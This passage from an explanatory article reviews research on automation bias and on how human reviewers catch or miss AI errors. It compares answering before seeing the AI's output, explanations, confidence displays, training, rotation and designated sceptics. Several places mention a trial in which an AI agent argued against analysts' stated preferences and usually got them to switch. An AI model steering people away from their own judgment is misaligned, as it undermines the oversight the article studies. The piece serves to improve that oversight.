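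Participants also rejected at least about a tenth of the AI's correct recommendations in the first block, since the AI was right 90% of the time and they were right 81% of the time. People who override a good AI and later follow a broken one need help telling right outputs from wrong ones, which a general warning to be more sceptical may not provide.

Only six of the 48 participants, three in each group, reported on their own that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Across the whole group, participants disagreed with the AI in at most 29% of the first ten cases and in 58% of the last ten. A hospital that tracked overrides across hundreds of decisions would see such a change, though one doctor who hears ten recordings can easily miss it. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share responsibility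 for detecting malfunctions.

### Why the results differ

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may have added more thought in the meal experiment than in the medical trial. Someone who saw the meal advice immediately could copy it without studying the picture. In the medical trial, even those who saw the AI's recommendation first heard the recording before answering.

The errors also differed in how easy they were to recognize. When the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrates in a meal, a person who looked carefully could see it on the plate. A faint heart murmur is harder to be sure of, and participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts at only 3 out of 5. An independent first answer helps little if the person abandons it as soon as the AI disagrees. Analysts in the coin-flip trial also usually switched when the agent argued against a preference they had already stated.

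Chance may explain part of the difference too, because the medical trial was small. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, also reports mixed results from other experiments. Agudo and colleagues found that people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI if they saw its assessment first. Cabitza and colleagues found that seeing the AI's advice first improved doctors' diagnoses overall but also made wrong advice more influential. When the doctors answered first, some clung to their own answer if the AI disagreed, and others trusted the AI too much later because it had agreed with them.

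The main drawback of having reviewers answer before they see the AI output is the extra time. If a loan application takes 12 minutes to review without AI and 8 with it, a lender that requires an unaided answer every time loses the whole saving, or about 133 hours a month for 2,000 applications. Requiring one for a random tenth of applications would add about 13 hours a month. The lender could then measure how reviewers respond when the AI disagrees with their first answers, and reviewers would get some practice without AI.

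It might also help to have a second person settle disagreements between a reviewer's first answer and the AI's. This person would need to see both answers without knowing which was the AI's. In the medical trial, people settled these disagreements themselves, often badly. Neither experiment tested using a second person.

### Explanations that make checking easier

In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Many developers had hoped that explanations would help people catch more errors. Accepting more outputs lowers both the catch rate and the false override rate, so it improves decisions only if the AI is right often enough.

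Later research on explanations in general is hardly more encouraging. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make users more accepting of a system without making decisions more accurate. In a study of 92 radiologists by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, heatmaps showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI helped only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they encouraged overdiagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Cecil and colleagues found that complicated explanations can overload people making hiring decisions. Very simple explanations can be worse, and in a study of 220 psychiatrists by Jacobs and colleagues, they were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

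The review does not pool the results statistically, and it excludes conference papers, where much of the research on how people use computers appears. It also treats automation bias and complacency as the same thing, so it can't show which of the two an explanation affects.

Explanations seem to help when they make the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran maze experiments with 731 people and argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but if an explanation shows the route, people can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

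The same reasoning applies to the earlier loan summary example, where a $10 check was worth making only if the AI's error rate was above 1.25%. If each figure in the summary linked to the line of the payslip it came from, the check might cost $4 and be worth making at any error rate above 0.5%. Adding a paragraph about why the AI rated the applicant as risky would make the check more expensive, because the reviewer would have to read it and still open the payslip.

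Links to the source make a wrong figure easy to find, but if the AI has left out the applicant's second loan, there is no link to click. This resembles the radiologists' problem with heatmaps. Reviewers would still need to search some files from the beginning.

Romeo and Conti note an apparent contradiction between evidence that harder thinking reduces overreliance and evidence that easier explanations do. They see it as part of a wider tension between simple and detailed explanations, not as a direct conflict. The purpose of the effort matters, since examining a payslip can reveal an error that deciphering an explanation may not. Participants in the meal experiment resisted more errors with cognitive forcing than with the ordinary designs, but didn't find it more difficult.

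### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence display can direct a reviewer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which such displays affected how much people relied on AI, but warn that reliable confidence figures for language models are still hard to calculate. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure to an explanation when the AI was unsure made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone.

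Even when a confidence display is informative, reviewers may pay less attention to the outputs it presents as safe. Suppose a lender's AI gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong and reviewers catch 30 of the errors. The lender then marks the 200 least certain outputs, which contain 35 of the errors, and reviewers catch 28 of those. If they catch fewer than two of the 15 errors in the unmarked outputs, they will catch fewer in total than they did without the display. A trial of a confidence display should therefore include planted errors among the high-confidence outputs.

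The amount of detail shown can also affect how much reviewers check. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people used a dashboard that showed either one overall matching score for each candidate or separate scores for education, skills and personality. People who saw the single score checked less, although their decisions were no worse. A single score may be good enough for routine cases, but it does little to help a reviewer find which part of an assessment is wrong.

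### The best case for each option

Judgment calls with several defensible answers need a different approach because reviewers have no error to find. The agent in the coin-flip trial argued for only one option. According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents present the strongest arguments for both sides or ask for the user's view first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents sometimes offer several options before an important action, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject.

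For the farming cooperative, an agent could explain that yield per hectare is easy to compare between farms, while yield per unit of cost shows whether the extra output was worth paying for. The analyst would then have to decide which measure answered the board's question. Seeing both arguments would at least show the analyst that there was a choice, which they might miss if the agent simply used its preferred measure.

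This is a sensible idea, but the trial did not test it. An agent that favours one option might unintentionally argue for it better, or the option presented first might have an advantage. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with an agent that argues for both options, randomizing only which comes first. If the analysts were choosing for themselves, they would pick the first option about half the time.

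Arguing for both sides could do harm when one of them is wrong. If a payslip shows an income of $5,000 a month, a persuasive case for $4,000 can only confuse the reviewer and lead to more false overrides. Presenting both cases would also roughly double the reading. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a design that would limit both problems, in which the AI explains alternatives only when its confidence is low. However, an agent can be highly confident in its preferred method when another is just as defensible, so for judgment calls it would be better to list in advance which choices need both cases.

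### What training can and can't do

Training could cover the subject itself, the AI's typical errors, or AI in general. The evidence is strongest for knowledge of the subject. In an experiment by Dikmen and Burns, summarized by Romeo and Conti, 40 university students evaluated loans with an AI. Students who also received information about lending relied less on its wrong predictions. Kücking and colleagues studied 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds and found that those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with false advice. They did not assign the training at random, so the trained staff may have differed in other ways.

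Warning people about AI errors can make them check more. In the hiring experiment, people who knew that the AI might be wrong checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. Stressing people's responsibility made no significant difference. Warnings are easy to give, but a short experiment can't show whether they still work after a reviewer has seen a thousand correct outputs.

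General courses about AI are less certain to help. Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 people identify aircraft with an AI's help. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to the right balance. The study compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, so it did not show that learning about AI causes overreliance. Still, an afternoon's introduction is more likely to produce moderate knowledge than expertise, so an organization should test reviewers afterwards to see whether the course helped.

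The order in which reviewers see examples also affects how much they rely on a system. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. A trainer who opens with only successes or only failures may give reviewers a lasting wrong impression. It would be safer to mix right and wrong outputs from the start, in roughly the proportion reviewers will see at work, and then give extra practice on the errors.

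### Rotation and a designated sceptic

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation so that people review while they are alert, because attention inevitably fades. They also suggest sharing long or high-stakes oversight among several people, and giving reviewers who miss a planted error a break, a different task or retraining. These proposals are also untested.

Rotation is most likely to help when reviewers are tired. It will do less for a reviewer who has learned that checking rarely finds anything, since they will still believe this after a week on other work. Teams also lose knowledge when reviewers rotate. A reviewer who has spent months on loan summaries may know that the AI tends to misread quarterly bonuses, and their replacement has to discover this again. A shared list of known errors would reduce that loss.

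A designated sceptic is a person assigned to look for reasons why the AI's output is wrong. Giving someone this role could help where colleagues feel awkward about slowing things down. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar measure, having a second person also review actions with serious consequences, but they don't test it.

The role could easily fail if the sceptic has to oppose everything. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a sceptic who objects to every output will be wrong 49 times in 50, and colleagues will soon ignore the objections. The sceptic should instead look for specific evidence against the output and be free to report finding none. Mitchell and colleagues propose a prompt for high-stakes approvals that would suit this role: "what evidence would change your mind?" Organizations would also be wise to use a sceptic only for important decisions and to rotate the role, so that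 the other reviewers don't come to see checking as someone else's job.

### Comparing the measures

Most of these experiments measured how often people accepted wrong advice, and far fewer reported how often they rejected good advice. An organization that tries one of these changes should therefore introduce it for randomly chosen reviewers and plant both wrong and correct outputs in every reviewer's work. In the table, "expected" marks a judgment about a likely effect that no experiment described here measured.

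| Measure | Errors caught | False overrides | Time | User acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | More in the meal experiment, which pooled three designs; no gain with heart sounds | Apparently more in the meal experiment | Expected: most of the AI's time saving lost | Forcing designs rated more complex, but not significantly less liked |
| Explaining the AI's reasoning | Often no more, sometimes fewer | Fewer if people accept more outputs | Expected: more reading | Often good |
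| Explanations that make checking cheaper | More in maze experiments | Expected: fewer | Expected: less per check | Expected: good |
| Confidence display | No significant gain over an explanation alone in the meal experiment | Expected: depends on calibration | Expected: almost none | Similar to an explanation alone |
| Best case for each option | Untested, and not applicable where no answer is wrong | Expected: more if one option is clearly wrong | Expected: about twice the reading | Untested |
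| Training in the subject | More in a small loan experiment | Not established | Expected: hours or days of training | Not established |
| Warning about AI errors | More checking in a hiring experiment | Expected: more if the warning is too strong | More time spent checking | Not established |
| Rotation | Untested | Untested | Expected: handovers and relearning | Untested |
| Designated sceptic | Untested | Expected: more if the sceptic must always object | Expected: a second person's time | Untested |
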